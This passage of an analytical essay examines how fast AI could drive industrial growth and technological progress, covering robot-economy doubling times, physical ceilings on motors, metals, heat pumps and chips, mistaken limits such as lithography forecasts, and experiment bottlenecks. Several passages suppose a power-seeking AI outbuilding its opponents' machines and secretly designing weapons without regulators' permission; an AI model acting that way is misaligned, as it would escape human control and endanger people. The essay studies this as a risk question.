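2. **Robots run the factories.** The number of robots at first doubles in about a year, and then faster as experience makes them cheaper to build.
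3. **Tiny machines build almost anything.** Doubling might then take days or weeks, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones.

For the second stage, Forethought compares what US manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their equipment. Output is about half the value, so the equipment could reproduce itself in roughly two years. Running it day and night under better management might halve that time. Forethought's two methods both give about a year, though an appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

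Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The total approaches six years, at which point the robots would in theory be multiplying infinitely fast. Some physical limit has to intervene before then, and Forethought uses biology to estimate it. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But this is weak evidence about how fast an industrial economy could copy itself, because animals don't have to make things like computer chips to reproduce.

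### Objections to rapid industrial growth

The most specific worry came from a reader of Binder's first part, who suspected that expanding advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long lead times by expanding production. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth slows only moderately.

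This reply doesn't answer the reader's objection, which is about time and complexity rather than cost. A table of purchases shows how much chipmaking equipment the economy bought in 2017, but not whether the few companies that make the most advanced machines could double their output every year, even with unlimited money.

Another objection is that some tasks, which the economists Jones and Tonetti call weak links, may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This answer works if most people can learn the remaining task, but less well if the task is, say, repairing chipmaking machines.

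*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, since a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. Others ask who would buy so much output, which is a reasonable question in an ordinary market economy. But an AI or a government that wants factories for its own purposes doesn't need customers.

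Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these estimates in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, thought the estimates showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. This seems fair, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all the necessary work, and his tables don't estimate whether or when it will.

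### Design skill or cheap labour?

Most of the growth in these scenarios comes from robots replacing workers. Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year is based on the factories and methods of 2017, so the only design improvements it includes are the AI and the robots themselves. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production would by itself greatly raise growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

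Jones and Tonetti's history of productivity also suggests that better machines helped mainly when companies gave them more of the work. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had still improved as fast as they did, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

Engineers chose most present methods to save labour, so design skill begins to matter once labour is cheap. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if a planner chose again from existing and past methods. He assumes that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. Offices then become unnecessary, equipment can be cheaper and wear out sooner, and old methods become attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much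 less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder finds that the best mix of methods would double the economy in four to eight months.

By this measure, American industry has gotten worse. Its methods can now reproduce themselves less than half as fast as those of 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with machines. A steelmaker could move up an S-curve for output per worker while its speed of reproduction fell.

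| What changes | Doubling time | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI replace workers, with the methods of 2017 | 9 months to 1.2 years | Cheap labour |
| A planner also chooses the best existing and older methods | 4 to 8 months | Planning that pays because labour is cheap |
| Engineers build Binder's solar system | 9 to 23 days, for the energy system only | New design, with abundant robot labour |

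Even the solar power system depends on cheap labour, because replacing every panel each year would be absurdly expensive at human wages. The pumping loop and the gravitational-wave detectors are purer examples of design skill because they need no robots, but neither would make an economy several times larger.

Delays also reduce what better design can achieve. Part 3 illustrates this with an economy whose equipment could produce its own value a times a year, but where new equipment takes L years to enter service. The growth rate g then satisfies

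g = a e^(-gL)

With a = 1 and a delay of six months, the economy doubles in about a year. If a designer makes the equipment ten times as productive but the delay stays the same, the economy doubles in about three months, so growth is less than four times as fast. An engineer who commented on part 3 proposed shortening the delay by making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale. The engineer estimated that machines a fifth of the normal size would give a doubling time of about five weeks. That would be a large gain from design alone, but the estimate is rough, and some processes, such as those in ovens, don't speed up this way.

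In the earlier calculation, an AI with 1% of the world's machines needed them to be 99 times better. It could instead have 99 times as many, which takes 6.6 doublings. If its opponents built no more machines, this would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, or two to four and a half years with Binder's best mix of existing methods. But the AI would still have only 1% if its opponents increased theirs at the same rate.

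## How close technologies are to their ceilings, and how well those ceilings are known

An AI with 1% of the world's machines could also catch up by making each machine better, if there is enough room for improvement. Vinding's examples, motors and pumps, have almost none. One reader of Vinding's essay objected that they were cherry-picked and offered heat pumps, crops and rock crushing as counterexamples, which are all far from their limits. Vinding replied that motors and pumps weren't meant to represent all technologies. The table lists both sets of examples, along with metals and computing, in order of how much room for improvement they have.

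| Technology and measure | Performance now | Limit | Headroom | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link: speed of the signal | Speed of light | Speed of light | 1 | Physical ceiling |
| Electric motor: motion per unit of electricity | About 90%, or 99% in the best large motors | 100% | 1.11, or 1.01 | Physical ceiling |
| Steel: energy per kilogram | 13 megajoules | 6.6 megajoules | 2.0 | Physical ceiling for steel made from ore |
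| Aluminium: energy per kilogram | 76 megajoules | 29 megajoules | 2.6 | Physical ceiling for aluminium made from ore |
| Heat pump: heat per unit of electricity, 10°C difference | About 4 | 29 | About 7 | Physical ceiling |
| Crops: share of sunlight turned into food | About 0.1% | 4.6% | Up to 46 | Paradigm limit |
| Rock crushing: share of energy that goes into breaking rock | About 1% | 100% | About 100 | Physical ceiling, loosely defined |
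| Present type of chip: calculations per joule | 10^13 | 2 × 10^15 | 200 | Paradigm limit, estimated |
| Any chip that erases information: calculations per joule | 10^13 | 3 × 10^19 | 3 million | Physical ceiling, with an assumption about the circuit |

The figures for metals come from Binder and those for chips from Forethought. The 99% motor is a 44-megawatt machine that the Swiss company ABB tested in 2017. Vinding gave long-distance communication as another example of a technology at its limit. Radio signals do travel at the speed of light, but signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of that speed.

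The heat pump's limit follows from a short calculation. The pump uses work W to take heat Qc from outdoors, and delivers Qh = Qc + W indoors. Heat Q at absolute temperature T carries entropy Q/T, and total entropy can't fall, so Qh/Th must be at least as large as Qc/Tc. Replacing Qc with Qh - W and rearranging gives

Qh/W ≤ Th / (Th - Tc)

With 20°C indoors and 10°C outdoors, this is 293/10, or about 29. Real heat pumps deliver about 4.

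Much of that sevenfold headroom lies outside the pump. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the fluid in the pump has to be hotter than the radiators when it gives up heat and colder than the outdoor air when it absorbs heat. If it gives up heat at 45°C and absorbs it at 0°C, the limit is 318/45, or 7.1, and a pump that delivers 4 already achieves more than half of that. A designer would gain more from larger radiators, which can run cooler, than from a better compressor.

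The limit for crops comes from Zhu, Long and Ort, who calculated in 2008 that plants such as wheat and rice can turn at most 4.6% of sunlight into plant matter, and maize and similar plants at most 6%. People can't eat the stalks, and many fields are bare for part of the year, so the real headroom is well below 46. But photosynthesis is only one way to capture sunlight, and Longi's perovskite-on-silicon solar cell already converts 35.5% of it into electricity.

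Rock crushing has the least certain limit. The 1% figure compares the energy a mill uses with the energy needed to create new surfaces in the rock. The same mill would look much more efficient if the benchmark were the energy needed to crack stones slowly, one at a time, in a press.

### The minimum energy to make a material

Binder made a much broader comparison, covering 123 metals and other materials. It plots the energy that industry uses to make a kilogram of each against the least energy that thermodynamics allows. That minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, depends only on the starting materials (ore, air and so on) and the products. For most of the 123 materials, it is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

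The gaps on Binder's plot look too large because the industrial figures count electricity as the fuel that power stations burn to generate it. Suppose making some material takes at least 15 megajoules, and a factory uses 30 megajoules of electricity. If power stations turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, the plot shows 75 megajoules, so the factory appears to use five times the minimum when it actually uses twice the minimum. A factory that runs on solar panels wouldn't burn that fuel.

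The world's best iron and aluminium plants use within about a factor of two of the physical minimum energy, according to a 2008 study by Worrell and colleagues that Binder cites. That ratio has barely changed in decades, although engineers have kept working on it. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. Because that equipment also takes energy and money to build, the useful room for improvement is smaller than the physical limit allows.

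For some materials the ratio means little. Eleven of the 123 have a minimum below zero, because making them could in principle release energy. Copper is one, because its ore often contains sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. Producers still use about 37 megajoules per kilogram. They have to process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and crushing it takes far more energy than the chemical reactions do.

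The aluminium oxide coating on Binder's solar panels is another odd case. Making it takes 200 megajoules per kilogram, against a minimum of 0.02. The minimum is so low because the raw material is already aluminium oxide. Nearly all the energy goes into purifying it and laying it down in a thin, even layer. A designer who cut energy use to 20 megajoules per kilogram would save 90% of the energy but still use a thousand times the minimum.

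Titanium is perhaps a better test for a superhuman designer than either. Its production uses far more energy than the minimum, so there is clearly room for improvement, but manufacturers still rely on the same process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

### Computing and AI

Computing has by far the most headroom of the technologies in the table. Its physical limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer showed is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

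Forethought converts this into calculations. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and leaves 8, so the chip loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13. The difference is about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which Forethought rounds down to 6. For chips of the present type, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold improvement, or about 2 orders of magnitude.

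Ten erasures per calculation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. With 1,000 erasures per calculation, the headroom would fall from 3 million to 30,000. But a reversible computer, which avoids discarding information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Cooling the chip doesn't get around the limit. At 30 kelvin, a tenth of room temperature, each erasure releases a tenth as much heat. But by the heat pump formula, a refrigerator needs at least nine units of work to remove each unit of heat from something that cold. Together, the erasure and the refrigeration use at least as much energy as the erasure alone would at room temperature.

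Forethought also estimates the headroom in AI software. It measures progress in *effective compute*, so software that needs half as much computing power for the same result counts as a doubling. The estimate has three steps:

1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10^24 calculations.
2. Training GPT-6 would take about 10^29, if training grew as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. (Forethought was writing in March 2025, before GPT-6 existed.) If each calculation were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as many as a person, which leaves 5 orders of magnitude for better software.
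3. Brains could be improved too. People spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution is a blind search, and a brain has to satisfy biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.

The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. That would be about three more jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

This estimate is much less solid than the one for chips, and no law of nature sets any of its numbers. A language model trained on medicine, law and dozens of languages has learned far more facts than any one person, so its training is less wasteful than the comparison suggests. Forethought accepts that a calculation in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in a brain. The third step is a judgment about how much better than a brain a learner could be, and the top of its range is a million times the bottom.

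The last part of the estimate covers making more chips. AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide around 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together these allow about 5 orders of magnitude of growth. Adding improvements in software and chip technology brings the total to about 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 if AI could use all the energy the sun emits.

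Forethought calls this a rough research note, and it leaves out regulation, diminishing returns and anything else that might stop progress earlier. But even its lowest estimate leaves room for a billion-fold improvement in software, and chips of the present type could still improve 200-fold. Errors in the estimates seem unlikely to mean that AI is as close to its ceiling as electric motors are. Vinding points out that computations per joule have been improving more slowly, and doubts that another paradigm will restore the old pace. Vinding may be right about the pace, but on Forethought's figures the slowdown began well before the limit.

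### When 10% better is ten times better

A 90% efficient electric motor has a headroom of 1.11, meaning it could produce at most 1.11 times as much mechanical output from the same electricity. Raising its efficiency to 99% would add only 10% to its output but cut its waste heat to a tenth, which matters far more when overheating limits the motor.

The same arithmetic applies to a missile defence system. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles. A system that stops 90% of them lets 10 through, and one that stops 99% lets 1 through. The better system stops only 10% more missiles, and both are close to the 100% ceiling, but the better one could leave a tenth as many cities destroyed.

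The ceiling can also depend on how the task is defined. An electric heater turns 100% of its electricity into heat, so it is already at the ceiling for that task. But a heat pump is much better at warming a house. It delivers four times as much heat for the same electricity, because it brings most of the heat in from outdoors.

For metals too, the distance to the ceiling depends on what is measured. Aluminium smelters are fairly close to the minimum energy per kilogram of metal. But if the goal is to multiply factories quickly, it also matters how soon a smelter has processed as much energy as it took to build. Binder estimates that this takes 38 days in the present aluminium industry, and could take 16 for a lighter smelting cell designed to last one year. For trucks, the time could fall much further, from 732 days to 38, mainly because most trucks now stand idle much of the time.

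One can make many technologies look nearly finished or barely started by choosing the measure after the fact. The sensible measure is the one that matters to whoever uses the machine. For an AI seeking power, that might be the number of missiles that get through defences or the time a factory takes to copy itself, neither of which is included in engineers' efficiency figures.

### Limits that turned out to be wrong

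Even with the right measure, the estimated limit may be wrong. Foster thought physics could often reveal a technology's limit in advance. His example was the sailing ship, whose sails can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, however good the design. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) tested this idea on optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto chips. Experts had been predicting the technology's end since 1977.

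Their predictions began with a sound formula for the smallest detail that a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures the size of the lens, and k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the light-sensitive coating on the chip. A larger lens prints finer details but keeps them sharp over a shallower depth, equal to 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be at least three times the resolution. With k1 at 1, that means an NA of at most 0.167. Experts doubted that wavelengths below 240 nanometres would be practical, so they put the resolution limit at 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

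All three numbers were wrong, as the table shows. The last row describes machines that came well after Henderson's study.

| What changed | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Limit in micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses, and chipmakers who could work with a shallower focus | 240 nm | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better coatings and process control, in research settings | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
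| Shorter wavelength, and water between lens and chip (late 2000s) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The leading lithography machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which made it very difficult to raise their numerical aperture (NA) above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses didn't have this problem, and Nikon and Canon soon made lenses that experts had thought impossible. Meanwhile, chipmakers learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allowed an NA of 0.5. When Henderson wrote, experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected chipmakers to start replacing optical machines within three or four years, which also proved wrong.

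The formula itself was correct, and it contains a real limit. No single exposure can print a regular pattern of lines with k1 below 0.25. Chipmakers have never broken that limit, but they print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times.

Believing in the wrong limit was expensive. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which uses much shorter wavelengths than optical lithography. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, researchers had drawn lines less than 100 nanometres wide with electron beams by 1960. Neither technology displaced optical lithography because, Pease argues, a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to replace it.

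Clayton Christensen found something similar in disk drives in 1992. Individual components followed S-curves, but the same component technology leveled off at much higher performance in some companies than in others. Christensen suggested that forecasting a plateau can cause it, because a company that expects a component to stop improving moves its engineers to something else. Henderson also mentions gas lighting, which improved so much when electric lamps arrived that it nearly bankrupted Edison's company.

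We can't tell from these cases how often predicted limits fail, because Henderson chose optical lithography for having lasted longer than predicted, and few people write papers about a limit that turned out to be where everyone expected. The cases do show how an error can persist among experts for years. The people who put the limit at 1.44 micrometres understood the physics, but they had stopped considering that the lens and the customer could change.

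### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems overturned a supposed limit in computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, where each condition involves at most three of n true-or-false variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, so each additional variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but these still took exponential time.

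The Exponential Time Hypothesis, in its usual form, stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ greater than zero. Nobody had proved it, but computer scientists believed it because decades of work had produced no algorithm that beat this bound. They then used it and a stronger version to show that many other problems were hard.

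One of those problems was edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text or genome into another. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that two researchers at MIT had proved that the best known algorithm for computing it was optimal if the stronger hypothesis was true. The Boston Globe's headline, "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn’t Exist," omitted that condition.

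On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT that beats exponential time. Aaronson (2026) puts its running time at roughly exp(n/√log n). The amount that each variable adds to the exponent, 1/√log n, gets smaller as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant δ. (The day before, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) had published a blog post titled "When is it plausible that a result is optimal?")

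Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens to do so. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether any exist. Both companies' results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The result has brought no practical gain so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of the two algorithms in OpenAI's paper tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Simpler algorithms may do better, and according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, there was a simpler refutation within about a month. The result doesn't supply a faster method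 for edit distance, but it removes the reason for thinking that one can't exist.

So a limit can be wrong without leaving useful room for improvement. The refutation still casts doubt on limits that are accepted because many clever people have failed to beat them. It is also direct evidence that AI can find what those people missed, at least in a subject where a computer can check the answer.

### Conjectures and laws

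Carnot's limit, by contrast, follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so it doesn't depend on what engineers have tried. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the idea behind it in 1824, and no machine has beaten it since. If an engine beat the limit, it could drive an ideal heat pump that returned more heat to the hot side than the engine took out. Together, the two machines would move heat from cold to hot without outside work, which would contradict the second law.

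A useful test of any supposed limit is to list what its derivation assumes about the design, because each added assumption gives a better designer another possible way around the limit. The heat pump limit derived above does not depend on the compressor, fluid or manufacturer, so improving any of these cannot get past it. The lithography forecast depended on a particular kind of lens and on what customers would accept. The Shockley–Queisser limit was calculated for solar cells with one junction, and it has held for those.

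The ceiling argument relies on both kinds of limit. For motors, pumps and bulk metals, it rests on conservation of energy and thermodynamics, and no designer will improve their energy efficiency by more than a factor of two or three. Physics also sets a ceiling for chips, but it is probably at least 30,000 times present performance unless chips must keep to their current paradigm. For robots, weapons and software, there is mostly no calculated ceiling. Anyone who claims that these technologies have little room left to improve is relying on a judgment about current designs, as the lithography experts did in 1977.

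## Whether designers could need fewer experiments or only think faster

Robots, weapons and software may well have a lot of room to improve, but that matters little if designers need decades to make the improvements. How long those improvements take depends on how many design cycles a technology needs and how much of each cycle is spent thinking.

Suppose a new engine takes 20 cycles, and each can begin only when the one before it has ended. In every cycle, engineers spend 3 months thinking and 9 months building and testing, so the project takes 20 years. For n cycles, each with thinking time t and building and testing time b, a designer who thinks s times as fast needs a total of

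n(t/s + b)

| Change | Cycles | Thinking per cycle | Building and testing per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 months | 9 months | 20 years |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 20 | 22 hours | 9 months | 15 years |
| Half as many cycles | 10 | 3 months | 9 months | 10 years |
| Both | 10 | 22 hours | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Both, with building and testing twice as fast | 10 | 22 hours | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |

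Faster thinking alone can save at most five years, because the engineers spent only five years thinking. Skipping 5 of the 20 cycles would also save five years. The gains from faster thinking also shrink quickly. Doubling human speed saves two and a half years, while going from 100 to 200 times human speed saves nine more days.

But fast designers can also think while they wait for results. At 100 times human speed, they could do 75 years' worth of human thinking during the nine months of building and testing in each cycle. If that is enough to work out what the next test would show, they can skip that test. The disagreement about superhuman designers is therefore largely about how often thought can replace a test.

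### How fast a machine could think

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machines could think 10,000 times as fast as people. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second. If matching one firing took 1,000 sequential transistor operations, a billion operations a second would do the work of a million firings, 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

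Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. It covers the signal a neuron sends but not the calculation that determines whether the neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that calculation took many more than 1,000 sequential steps.

For the engine, the exact speedup hardly matters. At 10,000 times human speed, three months of thinking takes 13 minutes, but the whole project finishes only 18 days sooner than at 100 times. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect machines to think better than people, copy themselves and share what they learn. Those abilities could matter much more than speed if they reduce the number of tests needed.

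### Ways to skip a test

Simulation replaces a physical test with a calculation. Suppose the engine needs 20 cycles because each test exposes a fault that the engineers then fix. If a simulation reveals half of those faults in advance, they need 10 cycles, and if it reveals nine in ten, they need 2.

But a simulation contains only the effects that somebody put into it, and the faults that cause the longest delays are often ones nobody thought of. The carmaker whose new steel hood vibrated with the engine had design methods that worked well for ordinary steel. Engineers also have to check a simulation against measurements, so a field usually needs many experiments before it can do without them.

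Some systems are hard to simulate even when the equations are right. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a paper first written in 2016, explains that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast by only ten days. Forecasting may still have room to improve, since Tetlock's superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were at 100. Unlike a weather forecaster, a designer can also choose a machine whose behaviour is easy to predict.

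Parallel testing means building many versions at once. Suppose engineers settle one choice among ten options in each of the engine's 20 cycles, building ten prototypes per cycle and 200 in all. They could settle two choices per cycle by building all 100 combinations. That would halve the number of cycles and take 1,000 prototypes in total, which cheap robot labour might make affordable. But settling three choices at once takes 1,000 prototypes per cycle, and settling all 20 at once takes 10^20. Parallel testing doesn't work if engineers need the result of one test to know the options for the next.

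Designers who choose better experiments learn more from each one. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate designs works, and each test shows whether it is in a particular group. A designer who always splits the remaining candidates in half needs 20 tests, while one whose tests each rule out only a tenth of them needs about 131. No series of yes-or-no tests can reliably find the working design in fewer than 20, however well the designer chooses them.

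To get below 20 tests, the designer has to measure more in each one. If every test has four distinguishable results instead of two, ten tests are enough. Better sensors can therefore shorten an S-curve even if the designer is no cleverer. None of this helps if the working design isn't among the million candidates.

### Experiments saved in AI-run laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment based on the results so far, and automated equipment carries it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of such laboratories, most of them in materials science and chemistry. A reference method needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the program to reach the same result, and this ratio tended to be larger when the program had more variables to adjust.

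Some of the savings were much larger. In one study of making thin palladium films, a program needed 100 steps to get results as good as 10,000 random ones. But that was a simulation based on earlier measurements, and in most of the comparisons, the program searched a table of experiments people had already done. Comparisons that use new physical experiments are rarer. In one, a program that tested 85 ways of making perovskite films for solar cells found four times as many good ones as a method that spread its tests evenly over the possibilities.

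The most common reference method was random choice, which isn't how engineers work. Random choice needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding something in the best 1%, because 0.99^69 is about one half. A sixfold saving reduces that to about 12. But a good chemist would probably need far fewer than 69, and the median doesn't show how many fewer. We therefore can't just divide the engine's 20 cycles by six, since the people who needed 20 weren't guessing at random.

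These figures are also hard to apply to the engine because fewer experiments don't always take less time. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 69 random experiments at once, because none depends on another. The program's 12 have to run one after another if it uses each result to choose the next, though some programs compromise by choosing experiments in batches. Running one at a time, the program is about six times as fast as random experiments in a laboratory with one machine, but slower in a laboratory with 69, although it still saves materials.

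*AutoSciLab* (2024) shows how much the number of experiments needed can vary with the task. In a problem about projectiles, its system used about 500 experiments, while an ordinary grid search needs about 10. In a problem about the energies of spin states, the paper reports that the system needed a hundredth as many evaluations as human intuition, although it also puts the total number of experiments at the same level for both.

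These studies are good evidence that a program can learn more from each experiment than a crude method does, but they are weak evidence about superhuman designers. One reason is that the programs are far less capable than current AI systems. Another is that people chose the variables in advance, as they did for most of the AI-found designs described earlier.

### A century of progress in ten years or in one

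In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicts that vast numbers of superhuman AIs would probably take only "a year or two" to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that fly at close to the speed of light. A technology that needs 20 cycles could arrive in two years only if the average cycle took at most about five weeks. That seems much harder for a spacecraft, but it might be possible for molecular machines, since many chemical reactions are quick and one laboratory can test a lot of molecules.

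Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more cautious view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

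Whether superhuman designers could need fewer experiments depends on what limits the task besides intelligence. Amodei lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from people and their institutions, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. More intelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

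Amodei still thinks returns to intelligence are high in biology, and expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. One reason is that people could have made some important discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers also make many of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lucky experiments.

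Amodei argues that experiments limit the pace of progress because they take time and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 in one, if each discovery needs several years of experiments done in sequence and an AI can work on thousands of discoveries at once. Very little would be ready after one year, but an enormous amount might be ready after ten.

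A better design can also need less testing. Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge trial to show that they do anything. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. The messenger-RNA vaccines for COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. If a drug is supposed to prevent a disease for ten years, researchers have to wait that long to find out whether it does.

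Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests. The argument for a tenfold speedup is weakest here, because if AI can keep finding ways to shorten experiments, it isn't clear why progress should stop at ten times the present pace. Amodei gives reasons to expect a limit, but the tenfold figure is a guess.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast it transforms society. They treat Amodei's compressed century as an example of a view that often ignores such obstacles, which is a little unfair because much of Amodei's essay is about obstacles. Their approach to clinical trials is not very different from Amodei's. They accept that trials are a bottleneck and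 ask whether regulators could change the rules or accept more testing by computer.

Their argument is strongest for products that people have to approve, buy and learn to use. It applies less well to an AI that designs weapons for itself in secret, because such an AI wouldn't ask regulators for permission. It would still have to wait for its tests, and for human suppliers and technicians as long as it depended on them.

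### The floor under a feedback loop

AI can also speed up the research that makes AI better, and some people expect this feedback loop to keep accelerating. One example in Ord's August 2026 paper on the possibility, written for Forethought, comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

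Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, however fast the researchers think. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on they get about 4,000 times faster every year, which is still ordinary exponential growth. Eventually they approach a physical limit and growth slows, so the whole history forms an S-curve.

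Ord calls the time one pass around the loop takes its generation time, and shows that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a floor, larger improvements on each pass can't make up for it. Once the generation time reaches that floor, growth is exponential if each pass multiplies capability by the same factor, and linear if each pass adds the same amount. Growth can stay faster than exponential only if the factor keeps rising.

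Ord thinks a floor is likely because improving AI involves many loops, some of them very slow. The table combines three of Ord's examples with Amodei's figures for experiments in biology.

| What researchers are improving or testing | Time for one pass | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The software around an AI model, or scaffold | Seconds | Ord |
| Cell cultures and some chemical reactions | Sometimes days or weeks | Amodei |
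| The main stage of training a model | Months | Ord |
| Treatments in animals | Months or more | Amodei |
| Treatments in people | Often years | Amodei |
| A successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips | Decades | Ord |

A fast improvement loop can't replace a slow one indefinitely. An AI might rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. AI could shorten most of these loops considerably, though probably not to zero.

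The engine's nine months of building and testing are a floor of this kind. But a floor doesn't make rapid progress safe. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speedup, with no explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best measurement of how much AI speeds up research was made at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

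Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates progress on Anthropic's index of model capabilities has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

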